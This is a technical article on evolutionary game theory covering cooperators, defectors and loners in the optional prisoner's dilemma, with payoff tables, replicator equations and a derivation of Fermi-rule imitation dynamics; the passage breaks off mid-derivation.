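# Cooperators, defectors and loners under pairwise imitation in a well-mixed population

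## The game, the population and the imitation rule in outline

The optional prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player can cooperate, defect or decline to play. A cooperator bears a cost to benefit the partner, while a defector accepts any benefit without bearing a cost. A player who declines, known as a loner, gets a small fixed payoff. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how successful strategies spread through imitation or reproduction, use this game to ask whether the freedom to stay out can sustain cooperation among strangers. In the simplest version, many players each hold one of the three strategies and meet partners at random. From time to time, a player compares payoffs with one other randomly chosen player and may switch to that player's strategy.

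### Why defection wins when everyone must play

Players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma cannot decline to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. Police hold two robbery suspects in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a firearms charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

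A gentler story in the same entry has the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one. Each prefers the other's colour, but would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to cooperate by handing over their cap or to keep it.

Four payoffs describe any such game: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $S$ for cooperating against a defector, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $P$ for mutual defection. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when $T > R > P > S$. One set of numbers will serve as the worked case throughout:

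| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $R = 1$ | $S = -0.2$ |
| Defect | $T = 1.2$ | $P = 0$ |

In both columns, the bottom number is 0.2 larger than the top one. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

Random matching extends this from a single encounter to the whole population. Suppose a share $x$ of the players cooperate and the rest defect. The following arithmetic is based on the table, not taken from a paper. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability $x$ and a defector with probability $1-x$, so the cooperator's average payoff is $x - 0.2(1-x) = 1.2x - 0.2$. A defector averages $1.2x$. Defectors are ahead by 0.2 at every value of $x$, so if players copy those who do better, cooperators decline until none remain. The average payoff over the whole population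 is $x$, so it falls from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects.

The argument depends on cooperators and defectors facing the same mix of partners. If cooperators met each other more often than by chance, the comparison could turn out differently. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, Szabó and Hauert mention two ways to avoid the result, both of which random one-off meetings rule out: the same pair may meet repeatedly, or players may sit in fixed places where cooperators can form clusters.

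### The loner

Beraldo and Sugden (2014), in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, give an everyday example. Two people make contact over the internet, one offering a product that has to be customised for the buyer and the other wanting such a product. Each has to contribute something before the deal is complete, and each may have a chance to gain by cheating. Trade is voluntary, so the would-be buyer can instead act as a loner and buy a standard item in a shop, which is worse than getting the customised product but better than paying a fraud. Beraldo and Sugden call this choice asocial, to distinguish it from the pro-social choice of cooperating and the anti-social choice of cheating.

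*Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) gives another illustration, Rousseau's stag hunters, who need each other to bring down a stag but can each catch a hare alone. The philosopher Philip Kitcher uses the example of a baboon that grooms itself instead of trading grooming with a partner who may do a sloppy job.

The loner's payoff, $\sigma$, lies between the payoffs for mutual defection, $P$, and mutual cooperation, $R$. In the worked case it is 0.3. In the standard game the loner's partner also gets $\sigma$, since no game takes place. With the option to stay out, defection is no longer dominant. Defecting is still the best move against a cooperator (1.2), but staying out is best against a defector (0.3 instead of 0). Against a loner all three moves yield 0.3, and this tie will matter later.

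### Where the option not to play came from

The idea that people can protect themselves by choosing whom to deal with is much older than game theory. Beraldo and Sugden find it in Adam Smith's 1763 remarks on trustworthiness among traders. Researchers were late to apply it to the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because the prisoners in the original story had no choice about taking part.

Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, studied this option in a model and a laboratory experiment. Their subjects earned more in total when they were free to refuse particular games, and those who intended to cooperate did relatively better than when they had to play. These intending cooperators were more willing to enter games and so met each other more often, but they had no special ability to spot defectors. As the Stanford Encyclopedia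 of Philosophy presents it, Orbell and Dawes's explanation is that people judge others by themselves, so those inclined to cooperate expect cooperation.

This experiment works by a different mechanism from the model with loners, so it does not support that model. In the model, a cooperator plays with anyone who is willing and a loner plays with no one. Nobody forms expectations, and cooperators are no more eager to enter than defectors are.

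In 1995 John Batali and Philip Kitcher compared compulsory and optional games in an evolutionary setting. They called games "optional" if players could signal their willingness to engage with particular opponents, and "semi-optional" if there were no such signals. The game with loners is semi-optional in their terms, but later authors have mostly dropped the distinction.

Christoph Hauert, György Szabó and their colleagues introduced the loner as a fixed type in a group of papers. The 2001 report on oscillations studied the public goods game, a group version of the prisoner's dilemma in which contributions to a common pool are multiplied by some factor and shared equally among contributors and free riders. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) published the results in *Science* under the title *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*. In the same year,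 Szabó and Hauert (2002) placed the players on a lattice in *Phase Transitions and Volunteering in Spatial Public Goods Games*. The two then studied the pairwise game in their paper on optional participation.

The *Science* paper describes the persistence of cooperation as extremely robust when groups can be larger than two. But Szabó and Hauert report that when a well-mixed population plays in pairs, it ends up with only loners, whatever mix it starts from.

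### The population as a point in a triangle

A population is well mixed when everyone is equally likely to meet, and to copy, anyone else. Hauert and colleagues spell out that chance decides both who plays with whom and who serves as a role model for whom. Beraldo and Sugden note that this assumption, together with anonymity, rules out reputation, reciprocity and third-party punishment, as well as explanations in which relatives or fellow group members mostly deal with each other. Any cooperation that survived under these conditions would have to do so through payoffs alone.

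It also makes the bookkeeping easy. Since no one has a fixed position, the only facts about the population that matter are the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners, written $x$, $y$ and $z$, with

$$x + y + z = 1.$$

If 500 of 1,000 players are cooperators, 300 are defectors and 200 are loners, the shares are $(x, y, z) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. In a very large population, adding or removing one player barely changes the shares, so they can vary smoothly.

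Any two shares determine the third, so a flat picture can show all possible populations, usually as points in an equilateral triangle. Each corner stands for a population with a single strategy. Along each edge one strategy is missing, and in the interior all three are present. The share of cooperators at a point is the point's distance from the edge opposite the cooperators' corner, divided by the triangle's height. The other two shares are measured the same way. At the centre, each strategy has a share of one third. As players change strategies, the population's point moves, and its path shows how the shares change over time.

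### Imitation and the replicator equation

The point moves through pairwise imitation. In the form that Hauert and colleagues used in 2001, a player occasionally compares payoffs with one other player chosen at random. If the other player earns more, the first copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Otherwise, the first player keeps their own strategy. For the pairwise game, Szabó and Hauert used a smoother rule, the Fermi function, under which players sometimes copy a strategy that earns less.

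The proportional rule leads to the replicator equation, the standard equation of the field. In words, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its payoff lies above the population average. In symbols, with $\pi_C$, $\pi_D$ and $\pi_L$ for the average payoffs of the three strategies and a dot for the rate of change over time,

$$\dot{x} = x(\pi_C - \bar{\pi}), \qquad \dot{y} = y(\pi_D - \bar{\pi}), \qquad \dot{z} = z(\pi_L - \bar{\pi}),$$

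where $\bar{\pi} = x\pi_C + y\pi_D + z\pi_L$ is the population average. The factor in front of each bracket is there because players can only copy what they see: a rare strategy has few models to offer. A strategy with share zero has none, so it stays at zero however well it would have done.

Biologists read the same equation as describing births and deaths, with payoffs as numbers of offspring. The mathematics is identical under both readings, though for human societies it seems more natural to think of people changing their minds.

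The table illustrates the equation for three populations in the worked case, with values again calculated from the definitions. In the first row, for instance, a cooperator gets $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.5$.

| Shares of C, D, L | $\pi_C$ | $\pi_D$ | $\pi_L$ | Average $\bar{\pi}$ | Growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.660 | 0.300 | 0.508 | D |
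| 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.188 | L |
| 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.346 | 0.366 | 0.300 | 0.305 | C and D |

Defectors gain when there are many cooperators, and loners gain once defectors are the majority. When nearly everyone is a loner, the few players who still take part do better than the loners.

### Rest points, saddles and the cycle along the edges

A rest point is a population composition at which the equations predict no change. All three corners are rest points because players there can only copy others of their own kind. A rest point is stable if a population that starts close to it stays close, and unstable if some small disturbances grow. A saddle is an unstable rest point that attracts from some directions and repels in others, like a mountain pass, where a ball can roll down the ridge towards the pass or down the slope away from it.

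The corner where everyone cooperates is a saddle. A few loners there get 0.3 while the cooperators get about 1, so the loners vanish, but a few defectors get 1.2 and spread. The all-defector corner is also a saddle, because a few cooperators there get $-0.2$ and vanish, while a few loners get 0.3 against the defectors' 0 and spread. Payoff differences are smaller near the all-loner corner, because a single cooperator or defector has no one to play with and gets 0.3 like everyone else. Szabó and Hauert point out that cooperation earns nothing extra until there are at least two cooperators. If there are no defectors, the cooperators then earn more than the loners and take over.

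The three edges of the triangle therefore form a closed circuit, from all cooperators to all defectors, then to all loners, and back to all cooperators. Mathematicians call such a chain of saddles a heteroclinic cycle, and it has the same pattern as rock-paper-scissors. Imitation alone can't take a population around the whole circuit, because a population moving along an edge stops at the next corner and stays there until someone introduces the next strategy.

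A rest point can also attract every path without being stable, if some of the paths that start near it make a long excursion before returning. Hauert and colleagues found this at the all-loner corner of their group game when the factor that multiplies contributions is 2 or less. Their populations went through brief bursts of cooperation and then returned to the loner strategy.

### Why the circle does not settle the matter

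Defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors, and cooperators displace loners, but this circuit does not determine whether all three strategies survive. Each displacement happens on an edge, where the third strategy is absent, while coexistence depends on what happens in the interior, where all three are present. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2005) reports that in a well-mixed population the swings there may grow until a single strategy is left, shrink until the three settle into a steady mixture, or continue at the same size forever, depending on how players revise their strategies.

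The pairwise game ends with loners alone, even though cooperators can displace loners and larger groups with the same cycle can sustain all three strategies. The last row of the table helps explain why. Nine in ten players there are loners, which should be when cooperation has its best chance, but while cooperators earn more than loners, defectors earn more than both.

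## Setting the payoffs of the optional prisoner's dilemma

Defectors earned more than cooperators in all three populations of the earlier table, even the one in which nine players in ten were loners. The payoff matrix explains why this happens in any mix. Each row gives a player's own move, each column the partner's move, and each cell what the player gets, with the numbers of the worked case:

| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner is a loner |
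|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $R = 1$ | $S = -0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ |
| Defect | $T = 1.2$ | $P = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ |
| Stay out | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ |

Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the same matrix and state the usual order of the payoffs:

$$T > R > \sigma > P > S.$$

### Why the payoffs come in this order

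Without $\sigma$, this is the order of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which gives players two motives to defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating, both against a cooperator, since $T > R$ (greed), and against a defector, since $P > S$ (fear).

The loner payoff has to lie between $P$ and $R$ for the third option to be interesting. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* uses the same ordering for groups, giving abstainers more than players get when nobody contributes but less than they would get from widespread cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rational player will therefore take part only if they expect their partner to cooperate. Taking part yields at least $R$ against a cooperator and at most $P$ against a defector.

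Some authors also require $R \ge (T+S)/2$. A cooperator and a defector who meet earn $T + S$ in total, and if this exceeded $2R$, mutual cooperation would no longer give a pair the highest total. The worked case meets this condition, since the mixed pair earns a total of 1 and two cooperators earn 2.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because players who compare earnings respond only to differences. Orbell and Dawes set the payoff for staying out to zero. Subtracting 0.3 from every entry puts the worked case in that form, with $R = 0.7$, $S = -0.5$, $T = 0.9$, $P = -0.3$ and $\sigma = 0$. The game is the same, but taking part now earns a positive amount only if the partner cooperates. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number also preserves their order, but it scales the differences, which matters if players are more likely to copy when the difference is large.

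### Average payoffs

In a large well-mixed population, a player's partner is a cooperator with probability $x$, a defector with probability $y$ and a loner with probability $z$. Weighting each row of the matrix by these probabilities gives

$$\pi_C = xR + yS + z\sigma, \qquad \pi_D = xT + yP + z\sigma, \qquad \pi_L = \sigma.$$

The loners' average doesn't depend on the mix, since they get $\sigma$ from every encounter.

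With equal shares of one third, the worked case gives (by direct calculation from these formulas)

$$\pi_C = \frac{1 - 0.2 + 0.3}{3} \approx 0.367, \qquad \pi_D = \frac{1.2 + 0 + 0.3}{3} = 0.5, \qquad \pi_L = 0.3.$$

The average payoff in the population is about 0.389. Cooperators earn more than loners but less than the average, so under the replicator equation the shares of both fall and only the defectors' share grows.

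Subtracting the cooperators' average from the defectors' gives

$$\pi_D - \pi_C = x(T - R) + y(P - S).$$

The terms in $z\sigma$ cancel because a loner gives the same payoff to a cooperator as to a defector. Both brackets are positive, so defectors earn more than cooperators in every population where anyone plays, whatever the value of $\sigma$. In the worked case both brackets equal 0.2, and the advantage is $0.2(x+y)$. Loners reduce this advantage by making games rarer.

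The comparison with loners is easier to read in terms of $f = x/(x+y)$, the share of cooperators among those who take part. A little algebra gives

$$\pi_C - \pi_L = (x+y)\,[\,fR + (1-f)S - \sigma\,],$$

$$\pi_D - \pi_L = (x+y)\,[\,fT + (1-f)P - \sigma\,].$$

The factor in front is the probability that the partner takes part, and the square bracket is the average gain over staying out when the partner does. In the worked case, the cooperators' bracket is positive when $f$ exceeds $5/12$, and the defectors' bracket is positive when $f$ exceeds $1/4$. If the fraction of participants who cooperate is between $1/4$ and $5/12$, defectors do better than loners and cooperators do worse than loners.

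All these differences contain the factor $x+y = 1-z$, so they approach zero as the share of loners $z$ approaches 1. In the next table, cooperators and defectors are equally common and the share of loners increases.

| Share of loners | $\pi_C$ | $\pi_D$ | $\pi_L$ | $\pi_D - \pi_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1/3 | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.133 |
| 0.90 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.300 | 0.020 |
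| 0.99 | 0.301 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.002 |

The payoffs rank in the same order in every row, and only the gaps between them change. Players who copy anyone with a higher payoff, however slight the difference, would therefore behave the same way in the last row as in the first, while players who copy with a probability proportional to the difference would rarely copy anyone in the last row.

### Two common simplifications

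Most researchers don't want to vary all five payoffs. Setting $R = 1$ and $P = 0$ only fixes the units and the zero point, which leaves $S$, $T$ and $\sigma$ free. Most papers also either fix $S$ or tie it to $T$, and either choice changes the game.

Following a 1992 spatial model by Martin Nowak and Robert May, Szabó and Hauert removed $S$ as a separate parameter by setting $R = 1$, $T = b$ and $S = P = 0$, with $b$ between 1 and 2. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is never worse than cooperating and is better against a cooperator. The defectors' advantage becomes $x(b-1)$, with no term for meetings with defectors, because cooperators and defectors both get 0 against a defector. The weak form therefore keeps the incentive to defect against a cooperator (greed) but removes the incentive to defect against a defector (fear).

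*Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* separately measures how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator and how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. When the loss is zero or negative but the gain is positive, the paper classes the game as Chicken, in which cooperators and defectors coexist. The weak dilemma, where the loss is exactly zero, is on the boundary. It doesn't produce coexistence in a well-mixed population, because the defectors' payoff advantage, $x(b-1)$, is positive as long as any cooperators remain. But defectors displace the last cooperators much more slowly than in a full prisoner's dilemma.

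Sharma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Small Bots, Big Impact*, keep both motives and tie them together. Their cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give the partner a benefit $B$ (they write $b$, which here already stands for the temptation in the weak form). The payoffs are then $R = B - c$, $S = -c$, $T = B$ and $P = 0$. Dividing them all by the net gain from mutual cooperation, $B - c$, leaves a single parameter, the dilemma strength:

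$$r = \frac{c}{B-c}, \qquad R = 1, \quad S = -r, \quad T = 1 + r, \quad P = 0.$$

The worked case has $r = 0.2$, which corresponds to a cooperator giving up 1 so that the other player gains 6. Song and Han's payoffs of $R = 1$, $S = -1$, $T = 2$ and $P = 0$ correspond to $r = 1$, a much harsher dilemma in which the other player gains only 2 when a cooperator gives up 1.

Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, call this the donation game, or the prisoner's dilemma with equal gains from switching. A cooperator who switches to defection saves $c$ whatever the partner does, so $T - R = P - S$. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) still uses this convention, setting both differences to 1 and weakening the dilemma by raising $R - P$. After rescaling, $r = 1/(R-P)$, so $R - P = 5$ reproduces the worked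 case.

The table compares the two forms with the same temptation, $T = 1.2$. The figures come from the formula for $\pi_D - \pi_C$.

| | Weak form, $b = 1.2$ | One-parameter form, $r = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating with a defector | 0 | −0.2 |
| Defectors' advantage over cooperators | $0.2x$ | $0.2(x+y)$ |
| Advantage at equal shares | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| Advantage with 2% cooperators and 98% defectors | 0.004 | 0.200 |

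The choice matters most in the last row. When cooperators are rare among defectors, a player gives up almost no payoff by cooperating in the weak form, but in the one-parameter form it gives up the same amount however common cooperators are.

In the one-parameter form, raising $r$ increases greed and fear by the same amount, so when a result changes with $r$, we can't tell which motive caused the change. Rescaling also divides the loner payoff by $B - c$. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 to give the partner 6, and a loner earns 1.5. Then $r = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1.5/5 = 0.3$. If the benefit drops to 3 and the loner's income stays at 1.5, $r$ rises to 0.5 and $\sigma$ rises to 0.75. Varying $r$ while holding $\sigma$ at 0.3 therefore means assuming that a loner's income shrinks along with the gains from cooperation, which may be reasonable in some applications.

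### If the loner payoff is too low or too high

If $\sigma$ is below $P$, the defectors' bracket, $fT + (1-f)P - \sigma$, is positive for every value of $f$, so defectors always earn more than loners. Loners can then no longer displace defectors, which breaks the circuit around the edges of the triangle. In practice, the game reverts to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

If $\sigma$ is above $R$, the circuit fails at a different step. Cooperators earn less than loners even when there are no defectors, so they can't displace loners. Defectors may still beat loners for a while, provided $\sigma$ is below $T$ and there are enough cooperators to exploit. With $\sigma = 1.1$ in the worked case, this would require more than about 92% of the participants to be cooperators.

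Jeong and colleagues reach matching conclusions for large populations arranged in a ring, where loners vanish if their payoff is below $P$, and cooperators and defectors both vanish if that payoff is above $R$.

### When the partner of someone who leaves gets nothing

The standard game assumes that a loner's partner also receives $\sigma$. This assumption fits a buyer and seller who can each fall back on an ordinary shop sale, but not someone whose collaborator leaves halfway through a joint project.

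Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) studied this second situation in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*. They started from a theory about the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that the people's communes had taken away farmers' right to leave a collective, and with it a check on free-riding. Other economists dispute this, and the model isn't meant to settle the matter. It is based on the idea of a farmer who leaves, forgoes the economies of scale and still has a small income from their own land.

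Shen and colleagues call such players exiters. They use the weak dilemma, and cooperators and defectors get 0 when they meet an exiter. With $\sigma$ for the exit payoff, the averages are

$$\pi_C = x, \qquad \pi_D = bx, \qquad \pi_{\text{exit}} = \sigma.$$

A single cooperator or defector in a population of exiters now gets 0 while everyone else gets $\sigma$, instead of tying with them as in the loner game. The difference is almost as large with a few more participants. In the earlier population of 8% cooperators, 2% defectors and 90% loners, the cooperators' average would drop from 0.346 to 0.076 and the defectors' from 0.366 to 0.096 if both got nothing when paired with a loner and the other payoffs stayed the same.

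This makes it hard for cooperation to return. When there are no defectors, cooperators in the loner game earn more than loners at any share above zero. In the exit game, they earn more only when their share of the population exceeds $\sigma$, which is 30% with the worked value. Random changes of strategy in a large population are unlikely to produce that many cooperators at once.

Shen and colleagues used replicator equations for a well-mixed population and found four rest points. Three are the corners of the triangle, and the fourth is a mixture of cooperators and exiters in which the cooperators' share is $\sigma$. Only the corner where everyone exits is stable, for any exit payoff between 0 and 1. Defectors can invade the all-cooperator corner, exiters can invade the all-defector corner, and a small disturbance drives the population away from the mixture in either direction. Even a tiny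 exit payoff therefore leads everyone to exit, so the option to leave does not promote cooperation by itself.

Exiting does help when combined with another mechanism that protects cooperators. Shen and colleagues also let pairs play repeatedly, with cooperators who stop cooperating once their partner has defected. If the chance that the game ends after each round is below $1/b$, the all-cooperator corner also becomes stable. Exiting then eliminates the defectors, and the population ends up at one of the two stable corners, depending on where it starts. Reputation has a similar effect.

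The one-shot result also holds without the weak dilemma's assumption that a cooperator loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, studies a game in which people can solve a shared problem for themselves alone, for instance by moving somewhere less exposed to climate change. A cooperator who meets such a person or a defector gets less than the payoff of mutual defection. Universal reliance on the individual solution is again the only stable outcome in a well-mixed population. Takesue contrasts this with the loner game, which he or she describes as having a rest point where all three strategies coexist. Pairwise games can't have such a point, because it would require equal payoffs and defectors always earn more than cooperators.

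The choice between $S = 0$ and $S < 0$ matters more when players have fixed neighbours on a lattice. Takesue found that with $T = 1.02$, a low payoff for the individual solution and no random strategy changes, cooperators and defectors coexisted at $S = 0$, while all three strategies coexisted at $S = -0.04$. But with $T = 1.6$, a negative $S$ widened the range of payoffs that led to full cooperation, so the weak form doesn't consistently bias results in one direction.

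The loner game and the exit game are two points on a scale. Let $\lambda$ be the payoff to a non-player's partner, so that $\lambda = \sigma$ for loners and $\lambda = 0$ for exiters. Without defectors, cooperators average $xR + (1-x)\lambda$, which exceeds $\sigma$ when

$$x > \frac{\sigma - \lambda}{R - \lambda}.$$

In the worked case, the required share is 30% for $\lambda = 0$, about 12.5% for $\lambda = 0.2$ and 1.4% for $\lambda = 0.29$. The exact tie in the loner game is thus a special case, and any loss to the partner creates a threshold that cooperators have to cross. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) similarly reports that, in group games where players can punish free riders, punishment is harder to sustain when people who stay out damage the public good than when they have no effect on it.

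Shen and colleagues regard the payoff to a loner's partner as practically irrelevant to the cycles they observed, since exiters produced them too. But those cycles occurred on networks, where a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators can do well even if most of the population has left. In a well-mixed population a cooperator has no such neighbours, so the payoff to a non-player's partner determines whether a few cooperators can spread again.

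## Deriving the equations from pairwise imitation

How fast the mix of cooperators, defectors and loners changes depends on their average payoffs and on how readily players respond to differences in payoff. The derivation starts with a single act of imitation and averages over many. The evolutionary theorist Arne Traulsen and several co-authors worked out most of the steps between 2005 and 2012, first for two strategies and then for any number. The figures in the worked case below are calculated directly from the formulas.

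### A single act of imitation

In a population of $N$ players, each event begins when chance picks one player to reconsider their strategy and another to serve as the model. Everyone is equally likely to fill either role. The first player is therefore a defector with probability $y$, the model is a cooperator with probability $x$, and this combination comes up with probability $xy$. (Nobody can be their own model, so the exact figure is $xyN/(N-1)$, but with 1,000 players the difference is only 0.1%.)

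If the two players have the same strategy, nothing changes. If their strategies differ, the first player may copy the model, but the model never copies the first player in the same event. The probability of copying depends on $u$, the model's payoff minus the first player's own:

$$p(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta u}}.$$

This is the Fermi function, where $\beta$ is the imitation strength. The payoffs are the averages $\pi_C$, $\pi_D$ and $\pi_L$, as if every player had met enough partners for chance differences in payoff to average out.

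The player copies with probability 1/2 when the two payoffs are equal, or when $\beta = 0$, whatever the payoffs. With $\beta = 10$, the probability of copying is 0.88 if the model earns 0.2 more than the player and 0.12 if the model earns 0.2 less. As $\beta$ grows, the rule approaches always copying a higher earner and never copying a lower one.

Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that multiplying every payoff by the same number has the same effect as changing $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the payoff units. If a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player gains 6, each player gets 5 from mutual cooperation, compared with 1 in the rescaled units of the worked case. An imitation strength of 2 in the original units is therefore the same as 10 in the worked case.

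### Where the formula came from

In physics, the Fermi function gives the probability that a particle occupies a state of a given energy at a given temperature, and $\beta$ corresponds to one divided by the temperature. The economist Lawrence Blume brought this kind of randomness into game theory with *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). Blume's players live on a lattice and usually choose the strategy with the highest payoff against their neighbours. They don't imitate, so they can take up a strategy that none of their neighbours uses.

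The imitation version dates from 1998, when Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, had each player compare total payoffs with one random neighbour. In earlier lattice models, players looked at all their neighbours and adopted the most successful strategy in the neighbourhood. Szabó and Tőke noted that their rule required less intelligence of the players, but they also chose it because it suited their approximation methods. They wrote the exponent as $-u/K$, where $K$ is the noise that allows "irrational choices", so $\beta = 1/K$.

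The symbol and name for the intensity of selection vary between papers. Sharma and colleagues write $1/\kappa$, Traulsen and Hauert (2009) write $w$ in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, and *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* uses $\beta$ and treats "imitation strength" and "intensity of selection" as synonyms.

### The six possible switches

With three strategies, six switches can occur. The probability of each switch is the chance of drawing the right pair in the right roles, multiplied by the chance of copying. The last column gives the values for the worked case at equal shares and $\beta = 10$, where $\pi_C \approx 0.367$, $\pi_D = 0.5$ and $\pi_L = 0.3$.

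| Switch | Probability per event | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| D becomes C | $xy\,p(\pi_C-\pi_D)$ | 0.0232 |
| C becomes D | $xy\,p(\pi_D-\pi_C)$ | 0.0879 |
| L becomes C | $xz\,p(\pi_C-\pi_L)$ | 0.0734 |
| C becomes L | $xz\,p(\pi_L-\pi_C)$ | 0.0377 |
| L becomes D | $yz\,p(\pi_D-\pi_L)$ | 0.0979 |
| D becomes L | $yz\,p(\pi_L-\pi_D)$ | 0.0132 |

For the first row, the chance of drawing a defector and then a cooperator is 1/9. The cooperator earns 0.133 less, so the defector copies the cooperator with probability $1/(1+e^{1.33}) \approx 0.209$. Multiplying the two gives 0.0232. Some players therefore switch to the worse strategy, but nearly four times as many switch from cooperation to defection as the other way.

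The six probabilities add up to 1/3. In another third of events the two players have the same strategy, and in the remaining third they differ but the first player does not copy.

### From switches to rates of change

What matters for the shares is the difference between opposite switches. Between cooperators and defectors, the net flow towards cooperation is

$$xy\,[\,p(u) - p(-u)\,], \qquad u = \pi_C - \pi_D.$$

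The bracket has a simple form. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of $p(-u) = 1/(1+e^{\beta u})$ by $e^{-\beta u}$ gives it the same denominator as $p(u)$, so

$$p(u)-p(-u) = \frac{1-e^{-\beta u}}{1+e^{-\beta u}} = \frac{e^{\beta u/2}-e^{-\beta u/2}}{e^{\beta u/2}+e^{-\beta u/2}} = \tanh\frac{\beta u}{2}.$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to 1 and passes through zero at $u = 0$. If cooperators and defectors earn the same payoff, the two flows cancel.

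One switch changes a share by $1/N$, so the expected change in $x$ from a single event is $1/N$ times the net flow into cooperation from the other two strategies. If $N$ events count as one unit of time, the $1/N$ cancels and the net flow is the rate of change of $x$. In this unit, which is called a Monte Carlo step in simulations, each player gets one chance to reconsider on average.

As $N$ grows, the random variation around this expected change becomes negligible. Traulsen and Hauert show how for two strategies. They start with the probability $P^\tau(j)$ that the population contains $j$ players of one type after $\tau$ events. Let $T^+_j$ and $T^-_j$ be the probabilities that the next event adds or removes one such player. After the next event there are $j$ such players if the number rose from $j-1$, fell from $j+1$, or was already $j$ and stayed there, so

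$$P^{\tau+1}(j) = T^+_{j-1}\,P^{\tau}(j-1)+T^-_{j+1}\,P^{\tau}(j+1)+(1-T^+_j-T^-_j)\,P^{\tau}(j).$$

They then replace $j$ by the share $x = j/N$ and $\tau$ by the time $t = \tau/N$, and expand both sides in powers of $1/N$. The terms without $1/N$ cancel. The next two orders give an equation for $\rho$, the probability density of the share:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[(T^+-T^-)\,\rho\big]+\frac{1}{2N}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\big[(T^++T^-)\,\rho\big].$$

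The first term on the right shifts the distribution and the second widens it. Only the second contains $1/N$, so in a very large population it becomes negligible, leaving $\dot{x} = T^+-T^-$. The word "drift" can be confusing here, because physicists use it for the first term, while biologists use "genetic drift" for the effect of the second.

Simulation results are consistent with this. Traulsen and Hauert simulated imitation under the Fermi rule in populations of 100 and of 10,000 players, with 20% initially using a dominant strategy. The distribution of outcomes quickly spread out in the small population but barely widened in the large one.

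The expansion isn't a proof, since it drops the higher-order terms without bounding them. Proofs exist for the related Moran process, in which players reproduce instead of copying. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) derives the replicator equation when payoffs have only a small influence on reproduction. *Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces* (2026) covers more general sets of strategies and obtains both a replicator term and a random one.

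### The three equations

Write $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for the three shares. Adding up the net flows into strategy $i$ gives

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j x_i x_j \tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_i-\pi_j)}{2}.$$

Written out for cooperators, defectors and loners, this is

$$\dot{x} = xy\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_C-\pi_D)}{2} + xz\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_C-\pi_L)}{2},$$

$$\dot{y} = xy\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_D-\pi_C)}{2} + yz\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_D-\pi_L)}{2},$$

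$$\dot{z} = xz\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_L-\pi_C)}{2} + yz\tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_L-\pi_D)}{2}.$$

The payoff differences in the worked case are $\pi_D-\pi_C = 0.2(x+y)$, $\pi_C-\pi_L = 0.7x-0.5y$ and $\pi_D-\pi_L = 0.9x-0.3y$. With $\beta = 10$ the equations become

$$\dot{x} = -xy\tanh(x+y) + xz\tanh(3.5x-2.5y),$$

$$\dot{y} = xy\tanh(x+y) + yz\tanh(4.5x-1.5y),$$

$$\dot{z} = -xz\tanh(3.5x-2.5y) - yz\tanh(4.5x-1.5y).$$

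At equal shares, the three different arguments of tanh are 2/3, 1/3 and 1, and the tanh values are 0.583, 0.322 and 0.762. Dividing by 9 gives a net flow of 0.0648 from cooperators to defectors, 0.0357 from loners to cooperators and 0.0846 from loners to defectors. The rates are therefore

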